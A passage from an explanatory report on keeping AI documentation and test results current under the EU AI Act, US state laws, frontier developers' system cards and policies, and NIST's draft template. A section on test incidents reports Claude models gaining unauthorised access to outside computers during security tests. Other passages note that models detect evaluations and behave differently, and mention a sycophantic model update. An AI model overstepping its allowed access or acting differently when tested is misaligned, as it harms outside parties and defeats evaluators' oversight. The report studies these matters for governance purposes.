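| Drift that makes the system non-compliant, once the provider has reason to think so | Only if the repair is itself a substantial modification | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system |
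| Drift that leads to unlawful discrimination | As above | Report a serious incident, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it |

The entry on discrimination matters for hiring because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths and injuries. But the reporting deadline runs from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident, and a provider that never calculates results separately for women and men may never notice discrimination between them.

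### Does drift alone require a new accuracy figure?

There is a good argument that the EU AI Act requires systems to be tested again after deployment. Article 15 requires consistent accuracy throughout a system's lifecycle. Under Article 72, the provider's monitoring must let it evaluate whether the system still complies, including with the accuracy requirement. It is hard to see how the provider of a hiring system could do this without scoring recent decisions against new labels. The documentation also has to stay up to date, which it wouldn't be if it still gave 90% as the expected accuracy after the actual accuracy had changed.

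The counterargument is that no article gives a date for a new test or a size of decline that would require one. Monitoring must be proportionate to the risks, and the provider writes the plan. The provider could track complaints and the share of applicants rejected, and measure accuracy only if one of these changed sharply. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, and a system that has slipped from 90% to 85% may still be accurate enough. If so, it would meet that requirement even though the accuracy figure in its instructions was wrong.

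The EU AI Act probably requires a provider to test its system again at some point, because nothing else would show that the system still complies, but it doesn't specify when. A provider that tests every three months and one that waits for complaints could both claim to follow the law, and nobody can be sure that the second is wrong until authorities or courts decide a case.

Cost is a weaker reason not to retest hiring systems than medical ones. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes at least 316 qualified applicants, by the formula used for the tuberculosis classifier. If one applicant in five is qualified, recruiters would have to read about 1,580 randomly chosen applications, including rejected ones, which would take about 105 hours at four minutes each. A vendor with many customers can easily afford this once a year. A small employer that wants to check the system on its own applicants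 can't, and may not have 1,580 of them. If the system learned from earlier decisions by similar people, the recruiters' labels may also reflect the same biases.

Two rules on data make the comparison harder. Providers and deployers must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months, so records from the start of a two-year decline may be gone before anyone checks for one. To check for bias by ethnicity, a provider also needs data that EU law treats as especially sensitive. The Digital Omnibus lets providers process such data for this purpose under strict conditions, including deleting it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period has ended. Deletion protects applicants but may leave the provider with the old result and without the data needed to rerun the test.

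### General-purpose models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. They have applied since August 2025. The developer of such a model must keep technical documentation up to date and give part of it to companies that build products on the model, with exceptions for some open-source models. (The maker of a hiring tool built on a language model needs this information, because an update to the model changes the tool as well.)

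Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its documentation form covers the model's design, distribution, intended uses, training, data and energy consumption. Developers who sign the code agree to update the form when the information changes, including for new versions of the model. They also agree to keep earlier forms for ten years after the model's release, which prevents the kind of loss of old records that occurred in New York. But the form is for authorities and companies that build on the model, and the code only encourages developers to consider publishing it.

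The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Under the code, the developer of such a model gives the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report explaining how the developer evaluated the model and why it considers the risks acceptable.

The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds. The code's examples include further training or new tools that change what the model can do, materially different uses of the model, a serious incident or near miss, and anything that undermines the validity of the original evaluations. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must complete the new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also provide an updated report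 at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the model is at least as safe as one already assessed.

These triggers go further than the rules for hiring systems because they include changes in how a model is used and in the quality of the tests, so even an unchanged model can need a new report. But they cover only large-scale risks. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 might not have required a new report, since a model can become much more sycophantic without weakening the case that it won't, for example, help someone build a biological weapon.

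Put to the four questions, the three sets of rules compare as follows:

| | Local Law 144 | AI Act: high-risk systems | AI Act and code: models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the record contain? | Selection or scoring rates, impact ratios, data source, audit date | Test data, labelling procedures, measures, results, declared accuracy | Evaluations, risks, safeguards, reasons for accepting the remaining risk |
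| What triggers a new measurement? | One year since the last audit | A substantial modification; otherwise the provider's monitoring plan | Changes that undermine the justification; six months for the most capable models if changed |
| Who measures? | An independent auditor | The provider, for hiring systems | The developer, in many cases with outside evaluators |
| Who sees the new result? | The public, though it may replace the old one | Authorities; deployers and the public through the instructions | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary |

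### Where the EU rules stand in December 2026

The Commission has had full powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The high-risk rules for systems such as hiring software were due to start on the same day, but the Digital Omnibus, which the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed them until December 2, 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, which would include the tuberculosis classifier, the rules now start on August 2, 2028.

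The postponement formally covers only the sections of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set out their requirements and most of the related duties, not the articles on monitoring and incident reports. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* concludes that these two articles have applied to AI in regulated products since August 2026. This follows the Act's wording on dates, but providers would have very little to monitor, because the requirements they are supposed to check don't apply yet. Another article exempts systems released before the high-risk rules begin, until someone significantly changes their design. The monitoring duty is therefore doubtful in practice until the Commission or a court clarifies it.

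The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The Commission now has until September 2, 2027, to publish guidance with a voluntary template, three months before the rules for hiring systems start. The European Union argues that the change lets providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. A document on IPEX, a platform for exchanges between the EU's parliaments, lists further guidelines in preparation on substantial modification and on monitoring after release. In the hiring example, the law is least clear on these two subjects.

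Harmonised standards are late too. These are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has cited one in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain why this matters for a law that mostly prescribes outcomes: without standards, every provider has to invent its own proof, and every assessor has to judge evidence in a different form. (ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard from 2023, doesn't give this presumption.)

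Bisconti and Galisai propose that the standards also specify when drift calls for a new test. The standards would separate checks a provider can run continuously from those it should repeat periodically, and identify the changes that call for a formal reassessment. The provider would write down its decision rule in advance and update its evidence when operating conditions shift as well as when it retrains the model. That would cover the hiring system whose applicants had changed. The researchers don't expect general standards to contain pass marks, because an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation may be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Pass marks would have to come from separate standards for each sector.

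### Was the delay justified?

The EU defends the delay mainly on practical grounds. The standards weren't ready, and many member states hadn't set up the authorities to supervise the rules. A provider that had to comply in August 2026 might have built an expensive testing system and then found a year later that the standard prescribed different measures. Each provider would also have chosen its own measures, which would have made results hard to compare. The EU maintains that the changes don't reduce the level of protection.

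That last claim is hard to accept for the period of the delay. Job applicants will go without the Act's protection for another 16 months, and recruitment software may spread considerably in that time. Much of what the Act requires also doesn't depend on a standard. For example, a provider can already record which version it tested, on whom and when, and have recruiters reread a random sample of applications a year later. The case for delay is much stronger for outside assessments, where the assessor needs an agreed method, than for basic records and monitoring.

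The delay also has a lasting effect because older systems are exempt. A hiring system on the market before December 2, 2027, stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling the same model to new customers after that date. The exemption is sensible, since forcing companies to redo finished products would be harsh. But each month of delay increases the number of exempt systems and gives providers a reason to release early and then avoid major improvements.

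Drift doesn't end the exemption, because it doesn't change the system's design. A private employer could still be using a 2027 hiring system in 2035, with its accuracy far below the original figure, and the Act's monitoring duties would never have applied to it. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final compliance deadline, August 2, 2030.

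## System cards and re-testing rules at frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, largely decide for themselves when to test those models again. Anthropic published the first re-testing policy in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each company lists the dangerous abilities it will test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes what would prompt it to test again. All three have since rewritten their policies, and the triggers for re-testing now rely less on numbers.

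### From model cards to system cards

Developers mostly report the results of these tests in system cards, which grew out of model cards because chatbots have other components besides the model. ChatGPT combines a language model with standing instructions, filters that block some requests, and tools such as web search. Testing the model alone can therefore miss both dangers and safeguards, as Arnold and colleagues warned in 2018 about services with several parts. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 compared an early version of the model with the released one, so readers could see what the safety work had changed.

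The 2018 proposal was for cards of one or two pages, but they have since become much longer. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) collected 22 model and system cards and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. A typical card now reports general ability, dangerous abilities, the model's behaviour, and the safeguards around it.

Even with all this detail, models aren't easy to compare. Campsie and colleagues point out that developers often choose different tests. Even when two cards include the same benchmark, they note, the models may have had different tools or different amounts of time to reason. Scores on several familiar benchmarks are also so close to the maximum that small differences mean little. Harder tests solve that problem, but their scores can't be compared directly with earlier results.

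### What OpenAI recorded about an image generator

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) is short and unusually easy to check because it gives counts as well as percentages. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images, such as violent or sexual ones, and ran them with and without thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it draws. The table shows how many forbidden images each mode produced and how many of those the filters would have caught.

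| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Forbidden images the filters caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Forbidden images the filters missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Share of all images that were harmless or caught | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The two modes look equally safe in the last row, but for different reasons. In thinking mode, the filters miss three times as large a share of forbidden images, but the model produces fewer of them. If an update made thinking mode produce forbidden images as often as standard mode does, and the filters stayed the same, the last figure would drop to about 97.2%, which means more than three times as many forbidden images would reach users. Readers could not predict this from the 99.2% alone.

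An AI grader labelled each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. Repeating the judgement reduces random errors but not errors the grader makes consistently, and the card doesn't compare the grader's labels with those of human reviewers. The grader labelled 2,427 images from standard mode as harmless. If 1% of those labels were wrong, there were about 24 more forbidden images, and any that the filters also missed should be added to the 27.

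OpenAI gave no confidence intervals, but calculating them from its counts puts the share of forbidden images caught at roughly 94% to 97% in standard mode and 84% to 90% in thinking mode. The true interval for thinking mode is wider than this calculation shows, because OpenAI ran the same prompts several times to collect enough forbidden images, and repeated answers to one prompt tend to be similar. The company also warns that its prompts don't represent ordinary use.

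The card is much vaguer about biological risks. A bioweapons expert judged that a few of the images might help a novice, so OpenAI applied the safeguards it uses for high-risk models. It then tested its filter on 772 images and reported only that the results were "comparable" to those of the equivalent filter for text. The card gives no number that later results could be compared with to see whether the filter had got worse.

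### Differences between the three companies' cards

Anthropic has, at least sometimes, been more careful about uncertainty. Its card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, gave a margin of error for the share of harmless answers. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, gave safety results as changes from the previous model. This helps people who already use the previous model, but readers can't tell from the change alone whether a fall of ten percentage points in forbidden answers was from 12% to 2% or from 50% to 40%. Google reported its tests for the most dangerous abilities in a separate document.

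All three companies use AI models to grade at least some of their safety tests, for the same cost reasons that apply to chatbots generally. Models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently, as Anthropic has reported in its own system cards. Better grading would not fix this, because the grades could be correct for behaviour that occurs only in tests.

The amount of outside testing allowed varies between companies and between models from the same company. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, early access to Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's image card names no outside organisation that tested the product. Anthropic gave METR (2026), a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ten business days of access to run tests on Claude Mythos 5.1. METR assessed whether the model could do AI research, relying mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on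 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. METR did the work unpaid and wrote the summary in the system card, and Anthropic could edit that text before METR approved it.

*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic withheld the same model from AISI. A British member of parliament objected that the institute can't do its job if it doesn't get models before release. No British law requires developers to provide them.

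### How OpenAI updated the GPT-5 card

When OpenAI releases a new version of a model, it usually publishes another card and leaves the old one in place. It released GPT-5 with a system card in August 2025, published an addendum for GPT-5.1 in November, and followed with *Update to GPT-5 System Card* for GPT-5.2 on December 11. The update describes OpenAI's safety measures as "largely the same" as those in the two earlier documents. A customer who wants to know how OpenAI protects GPT-5.2 therefore has to read all three and work out which parts of the first two still apply.

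This method keeps earlier results available, an advantage over New York's bias audits, where a new report often replaced the old one at the same web address. Anyone can still look up what OpenAI recorded about GPT-5 in August 2025. The method also saves OpenAI from rewriting unchanged passages, which matters when releases are frequent. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index, lists eight GPT models between August 2025 and September 2026.

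A new card describes a new model, which is a disadvantage for businesses still using an older one. A business that kept using GPT-5 after GPT-5.2 came out got no new measurements of GPT-5 from the December update. Each model may have had only one round of tests, even though cards published in quick succession can look like regular retesting.

### From numbers to "significantly more capable"

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all started with numerical triggers for re-testing. In 2023, Anthropic promised to test a model every three months and whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute combines the computing power spent on training with the efficiency of the training method. OpenAI's first framework set the trigger at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of further training.

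In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and that the delay had improved the tests. Its staff had used the time to work on elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by letting it reason step by step. The company extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six. It also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, so they could have understated a model's abilities.

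The table compares later versions of the three policies.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models | Analysis of any public release that is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed | Tests of every frontier model it plans to release | Assessment at the first public release of a frontier model |
| Changes to a released model | Covered in the next Risk Report | New tests if a change in how people can use it makes the old report inapplicable, or if an update brings an unexpectedly large gain | New assessment if a later version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better |
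| Lapse of time | Risk Report every three to six months | No fixed interval | No fixed interval |
| Models only staff use | Analysis within 30 days of finding that one may pose significantly greater risks | Tests of AI agents that go well beyond earlier ones | Assessment of certain high-risk internal uses |

OpenAI's rule about changes in use comes closest to covering a case like the tuberculosis classifier's move to a screening van. If OpenAI publishes a model's parameters or lets customers train it further, the old assessment may no longer apply, even though the model itself is the same. But the framework covers only biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, so the sycophantic GPT-4o update would not have triggered a new assessment, no matter how large the change in behaviour.

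Words such as "significantly" and "materially" let the company decide whether a model has changed enough to need re-testing. A trigger based on training compute was crude, since better tools can make a model more dangerous without any extra training, but two people with the same records would have agreed on whether the company had reached it.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic is the only one of the three developers whose policy in the table sets a reporting schedule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months on all models available to the public, and on internal models that pose much greater risks than earlier models. The company must describe the evidence on each model and any noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the last report, and explain why it considers the benefits worth the risks. The reports must therefore cover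 a model for as long as it is publicly available, even if it has not changed.

The policy doesn't require Anthropic to rerun the old tests, though. The company may analyse similar models together, and can presumably cite results it already has. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, spends more than 60 pages on the danger that a model might act against its developers' intentions, nearly all of them on Mythos 5 and a model listed only as "Model 2". A single section of about one page covers all the other models. Focusing on the most capable models is sensible, but a customer who uses an older one learns little about whether its test results still hold.

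The reports have revealed some failures. The August edition raised Anthropic's risk rating for misbehaviour by its own models from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also raised an earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons after discovering that one of its filters had had a gap for eleven months. This reassessment was useful because Anthropic told readers that a conclusion it had published was too favourable. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of the reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed a lot that it didn't have to.

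Outside reviews have also led to corrections. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 and March 3 versions of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and expected the public text to change to match the later version. In May, METR (2026) concluded that another report from February contained too little evidence for its claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. That evidence included a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, mainly because tests and experience since the model's release supported it. It published its original review alongside the updated one.

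### Was the speed-up 1.97 or 2?

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, and AI's contribution is plausibly a substantial reason. Once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, any Risk Report with significant redactions must go to at least one outside reviewer for a full review.

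In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the unpublished version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

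METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold.

The public wording was arithmetically defensible but misleading, because nobody can measure the speed-up precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared recent progress with progress before October 2025, using a score that combines many benchmarks. Brinsa reports that its main analysis gave a ratio of 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the METR team settled on about two. They also considered other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted.

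Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers speed up. This is a legitimate concern, and perhaps also a safety concern, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as writing in November that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

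Reviewers' freedom to publish also varies. The terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) let Anthropic veto the whole review, and readers would never have learned of it if Anthropic had done so. Anthropic neither vetoed the review nor redacted any of it, and the three METR researchers kept their conclusions. They expect different terms in future.

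### Test incidents that came to light months later

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during three security tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a mistake in the test setup had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

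Anthropic had missed this case in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. That set was incomplete, and the company found the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. It then checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. Anthropic found no further cases as serious as the four.

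The wider search deliberately included many transcripts from tests in which nothing of the kind could have happened, so four in 481 million isn't a failure rate. A failure rate depends on how often a model had the opportunity, and a separate test by AISI gives a better idea of that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits of the test, in ways that affected real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%). AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, and the model ran without the security filters that protect Anthropic's generally available products. The figure comes from one demanding test, so a business can't use it to estimate how often the product it uses would do the same.

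Anthropic blamed poor operational security and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), earlier system cards had already described both tendencies in the models. If so, the cards correctly described the kind of problem, but readers could hardly have guessed from them that the problem would reach other people's computers.

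Anthropic published its findings as separate posts. It is unclear whether it also amended the original cards, which its policy doesn't require. The investigations were not quite reassessments, because Anthropic was examining new events instead of repeating a test from a card, and so had no earlier score to compare. After an incident with its own models, OpenAI acknowledged that the field has no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that appears during training, testing or use, and said it was working on one.

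### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, is the best-known comparison of what developers disclose. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no items about how the company built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. For the December 2025 edition, the researchers invited companies to submit this information and gathered it themselves when a company didn't.

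The 13 companies in that edition scored 41 out of 100 on average. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney lowest, with 14 each. Anthropic (46), Google (41) and OpenAI (35), the three companies with the most elaborate safety policies, were in the middle. The new edition had more items on monitoring and on data about use. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened after release, including how many people used a model and with what effects.

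The average had been 58 in 2024, and the researchers concluded that transparency had declined. Some of the fall must come from changes to the index, because the researchers replaced many items and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. A company that published the same information in both years could have lost points. The score also measures only whether information is public, so a developer gets the same credit for disclosing a weak monitoring plan as a good one.

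### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned part of this voluntary system into law. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

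A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A large developer must include a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. Developers must report serious safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

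SB 53 requires a new report when a model is "substantially modified," but it leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they will apply that term. A developer could set the threshold so high that most updates need no report, and it would break the law only if it ignored its own threshold. The EU AI Act, by contrast, defines "substantial modification" for high-risk systems. Under both laws, drift alone doesn't count as a modification.

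New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, including the reports on new and substantially modified models, but gives large developers only 72 hours to report safety incidents. Neither state requires developers to retest a released model after a set time. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter on this point. It calls for updates at least every six months for the most capable models if they have changed.

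These laws have made developers' own policies more important. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI, describes these policies as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A company that breaks a promise it once made voluntarily can now be fined up to $1 million, although it can still change the promise.

### Should developers be free to rewrite their rules?

Anthropic released five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. It has decent reasons for revising quickly. Tests that were difficult last year may now be too easy to show a change, and the 2024 deadline gave staff a reason to finish tests before they had done them well. Revision can also fix ambiguous wording. Version 3.0 defined the research threshold as compressing two years of progress into one, which could have meant either faster progress in AI or more productive researchers.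 Five weeks later, Anthropic clarified that it meant faster progress. Anthropic (2026) presents version 3.0 as the result of more than two years' experience with what worked and what didn't.

The company's revisions are also easy to follow because it keeps all earlier versions online, marks the changes in most of them, and records the reasons. This lets critics see exactly what it has removed. Few other organisations in this field do as much.

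The February revision removed a substantive commitment. GovAI notes that Anthropic had originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy is mainly about flexibility.

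The argument about competition may justify a different decision about whether to pause, but it doesn't justify leaving readers unsure what a test found. The critics' case is stronger on this point. A developer that picks the measure, sets the threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it and words the announcement can make a result look better at each step without being dishonest. In the case of the research threshold, the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" gave the public a firmer answer than Anthropic itself had.

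Anthropic's policy provides a partial remedy through outside review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and a trust independent of shareholders must approve them. But a full review is compulsory only if Anthropic has decided both that a model crossed the research threshold and that its report is heavily redacted, or if the trust asks for one. The policy also calls for a third party to check about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. Like an ISO certificate, this check can show that Anthropic published its reports on time, but not that the numbers in them were right.

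A developer could keep most of its flexibility and still be easier to check. When it changes a threshold or a test, it could report the next result under both the old and new versions, as Dutta and colleagues did with three definitions of sepsis. This would take little extra work where the developer already has the data. For the research threshold, it would also have to publish the range of its estimate, so that readers don't mistake a result such as "between 1.1 and 2.9" for a clear finding that the threshold wasn't reached.

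## NIST's 2026 draft template and other proposals for keeping records current

In July 2026, NIST published NIST AI 300-1, a draft template by Amironesei and Dunietz for documents on AI models and datasets. Developers who follow it can leave out test results. NIST calls it a "zero draft", meaning a thorough first version for a standards body to take over. NIST plans to submit the final text to INCITS/AI, a US committee that can propose it to the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations. NIST will then be one of many participants, so the eventual standard may be quite different from the draft.

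### Required, recommended and optional fields

The standard would be voluntary, so its requirements would create no legal duty. They would matter only to a developer that claims its document conforms to the standard, and that claim would be false if a required field were missing. Developers should fill in recommended fields in most circumstances, but a document can conform without them. They are free to leave out optional fields.

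The base template for models has eight main fields. A profile adapts it to a particular use, such as medical software or one country's rules. Anyone can write a profile, which can add more detailed fields or make optional fields required, but can't relax the base template's requirements. Amironesei and Dunietz supply a default profile for general use. Developers must state whether their document conforms to the base template or to a named profile.

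| Main field | Base template | Default profile | Details most relevant to retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required | Version number of the document (required) |
| Intended use | Optional | Recommended | Known limitations (recommended if users might otherwise try something unsuitable) |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required if outsiders get the model under specific terms | None |
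| Design | Optional | Recommended | Performance measures the designers aimed for (optional) |
| Training | Optional | Recommended | Training datasets (recommended) |
| Evaluation | Optional | Recommended | Measures and results (recommended); confidence intervals (optional) |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended | Monitoring methods (recommended); change log and post-deployment reports (optional) |
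| Governance | Recommended | Recommended | Checks that the document is accurate (recommended) |

A document that only identifies the model conforms to the base template. The default profile is considerably better because it recommends that developers describe how they monitor performance, "including methods for detecting drift and otherwise re-evaluating". The original model card had no section for this. But the recommendation covers only the methods, and any results belong under post-deployment reports, which are optional.

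The default profile gives incident reports slightly more weight, recommending them if the model was already in use when the developer published the current version of the document. However, a slow loss of accuracy may never produce anything a developer would call an incident.

The document's own version number is useful because a developer may correct or extend the document while the model stays the same. But the change log covers changes to the model, not to the document, so a reader who sees that version 1.3 has replaced version 1.2 may not be able to tell whether the developer fixed a spelling mistake or added a bad test result. The template also has no separate field for the date of a test. The closest is the field on performance limitations, whose description mentions the timing and frequency of evaluations.

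(Oddly, the default profile requires the document's version number but only recommends the model's. For datasets that outsiders can use, it requires both, along with the release date.)

### A conforming card with no results from after release

Suppose the maker of the tuberculosis classifier publishes this card in March 2026 and claims that it conforms to the default profile:

| Field | Status | Entry |
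|---|---|---|
| Description | Required | Neural network that marks chest X-rays "flag" or "clear" for tuberculosis |
| Model version | Recommended | 1.0 |
| Release date | Recommended | March 2026 |
| Document version | Required | 1.0 |
| Licence | Required in this case | Hospitals may use the model under a paid contract and may not pass it on |
| Measures and results | Recommended | Sensitivity 90%, specificity 90%, on 1,000 patients at a chest clinic |
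| Monitoring methods | Recommended | The maker reviews complaints and checks each month whether the share of flagged X-rays has changed |
| Change log | Optional | No entry |
| Post-deployment reports | Optional | No entry |

The profile would also require a retirement date if the maker had planned one, and an attribution notice if the licence required it. Neither condition applies here, so the claim is valid.

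Two years later, many hospitals have new X-ray machines. The maker tests the classifier on images from these machines, finds a sensitivity of 60%, and files the figure internally. The public card still lists 90% and still conforms. It would conform even if the maker deleted that figure, because the default profile only recommends including results.

The draft's clause on what Amironesei and Dunietz call freshness wouldn't help much. Under it, a document presented as current should be up to date "with the most recent version of a dataset or model". The classifier is still version 1.0, so its card meets this standard even if the conditions in which it is used have changed. A developer would fail to meet the standard if it released version 2.0 and left the old card online as the current one.

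The maker has arguably neglected another recommendation, that documents should contain what their readers need from all stages of a model's life, because a hospital choosing a classifier needs to know about the 60%. But this is also only a recommendation, and the maker decides what readers need.

### Detail against currency

Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that a more thorough document is harder to keep current. They leave each organisation to decide how much detail to give up, and suggest building documents from separate parts, so that a developer can replace one without rewriting the rest.

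That is sensible advice for a system card of 30,000 words, but the trade-off is weaker for retesting. Adding "60% on new machines, March 2028" to the classifier's card takes a minute. The hard part is finding a few hundred people with confirmed tuberculosis, and shortening the card doesn't make that easier. A developer short of time could cut the account of the model's architecture and still keep the test results up to date.

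### Annotators and the quality of labels

The default profile for datasets covers labels better than the 2018 datasheets, which had no question about how often annotators agreed. The profile recommends describing the annotation process, the annotators' role and the "methodology regarding inter-annotator agreement".

The word "methodology" allows a developer to describe how data was labelled without reporting how closely the labellers agreed. For example, if two doctors labelled the X-rays, the developer could write that a third doctor settled their disagreements, but omit that the first two had a kappa of only 0.5. Methods for finding mislabelled examples belong in a separate, optional field on quality control.

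The profile requires evidence of quality for a dataset but only recommends it for a model, although hospitals buy the model. If the dataset has at least one defined task, the developer must describe how it assessed whether the data suit their purpose and what it found.

The dataset profile also applies to data used to test a model, if the developer chooses to document them. Developers may relax its requirements when they don't have the information or can't reveal it. This is reasonable for a test set bought from another company, but readers may then learn least about the labels in datasets that outsiders can't inspect.

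### Why the template leaves out whole systems

NIST originally considered covering AI systems as well. In September 2025, its *Extended Outline* proposed narrowing the scope to datasets and models. According to the July draft, this was because ways of documenting whole systems are less mature. Amironesei and Dunietz also found no principled way to include some components, such as a filter that blocks harmful output, while leaving out others.

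The template covers the model but not the filters around it, which is a problem for products like OpenAI's image generator. The share of test images that were forbidden fits the template because it describes the model, but the share of those that got past the filters doesn't, although it affects what users see. If OpenAI replaced the filters with worse ones, a document on the model could still be accurate in every field. Developers can add their own main fields, but if each does so differently, the results will be hard to compare.

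In its comments on the 2025 outline, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, asked for clearer guidance on documenting systems and advice on how often to update documentation, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The July draft still excludes systems and suggests no interval between updates.

BSA (2025), the trade association for business software companies, instead asked for different tiers of documentation and better protection of proprietary information. The July draft is closer to BSA's requests than to CDT's, since it advises developers to omit proprietary information and says public documents are expected to contain less than those for customers or regulators.

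Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* reports suggestions for plain-language examples, mock templates and trials outside the technology sector. The July draft has no filled-in example yet. Amironesei and Dunietz asked reviewers what kind of example would help, and invited organisations to try the templates and report back.

NIST set September 16, 2026, as the deadline for comments and described the next revision as "possibly final". It doesn't appear to have published that revision yet.

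### Is so much flexibility necessary?

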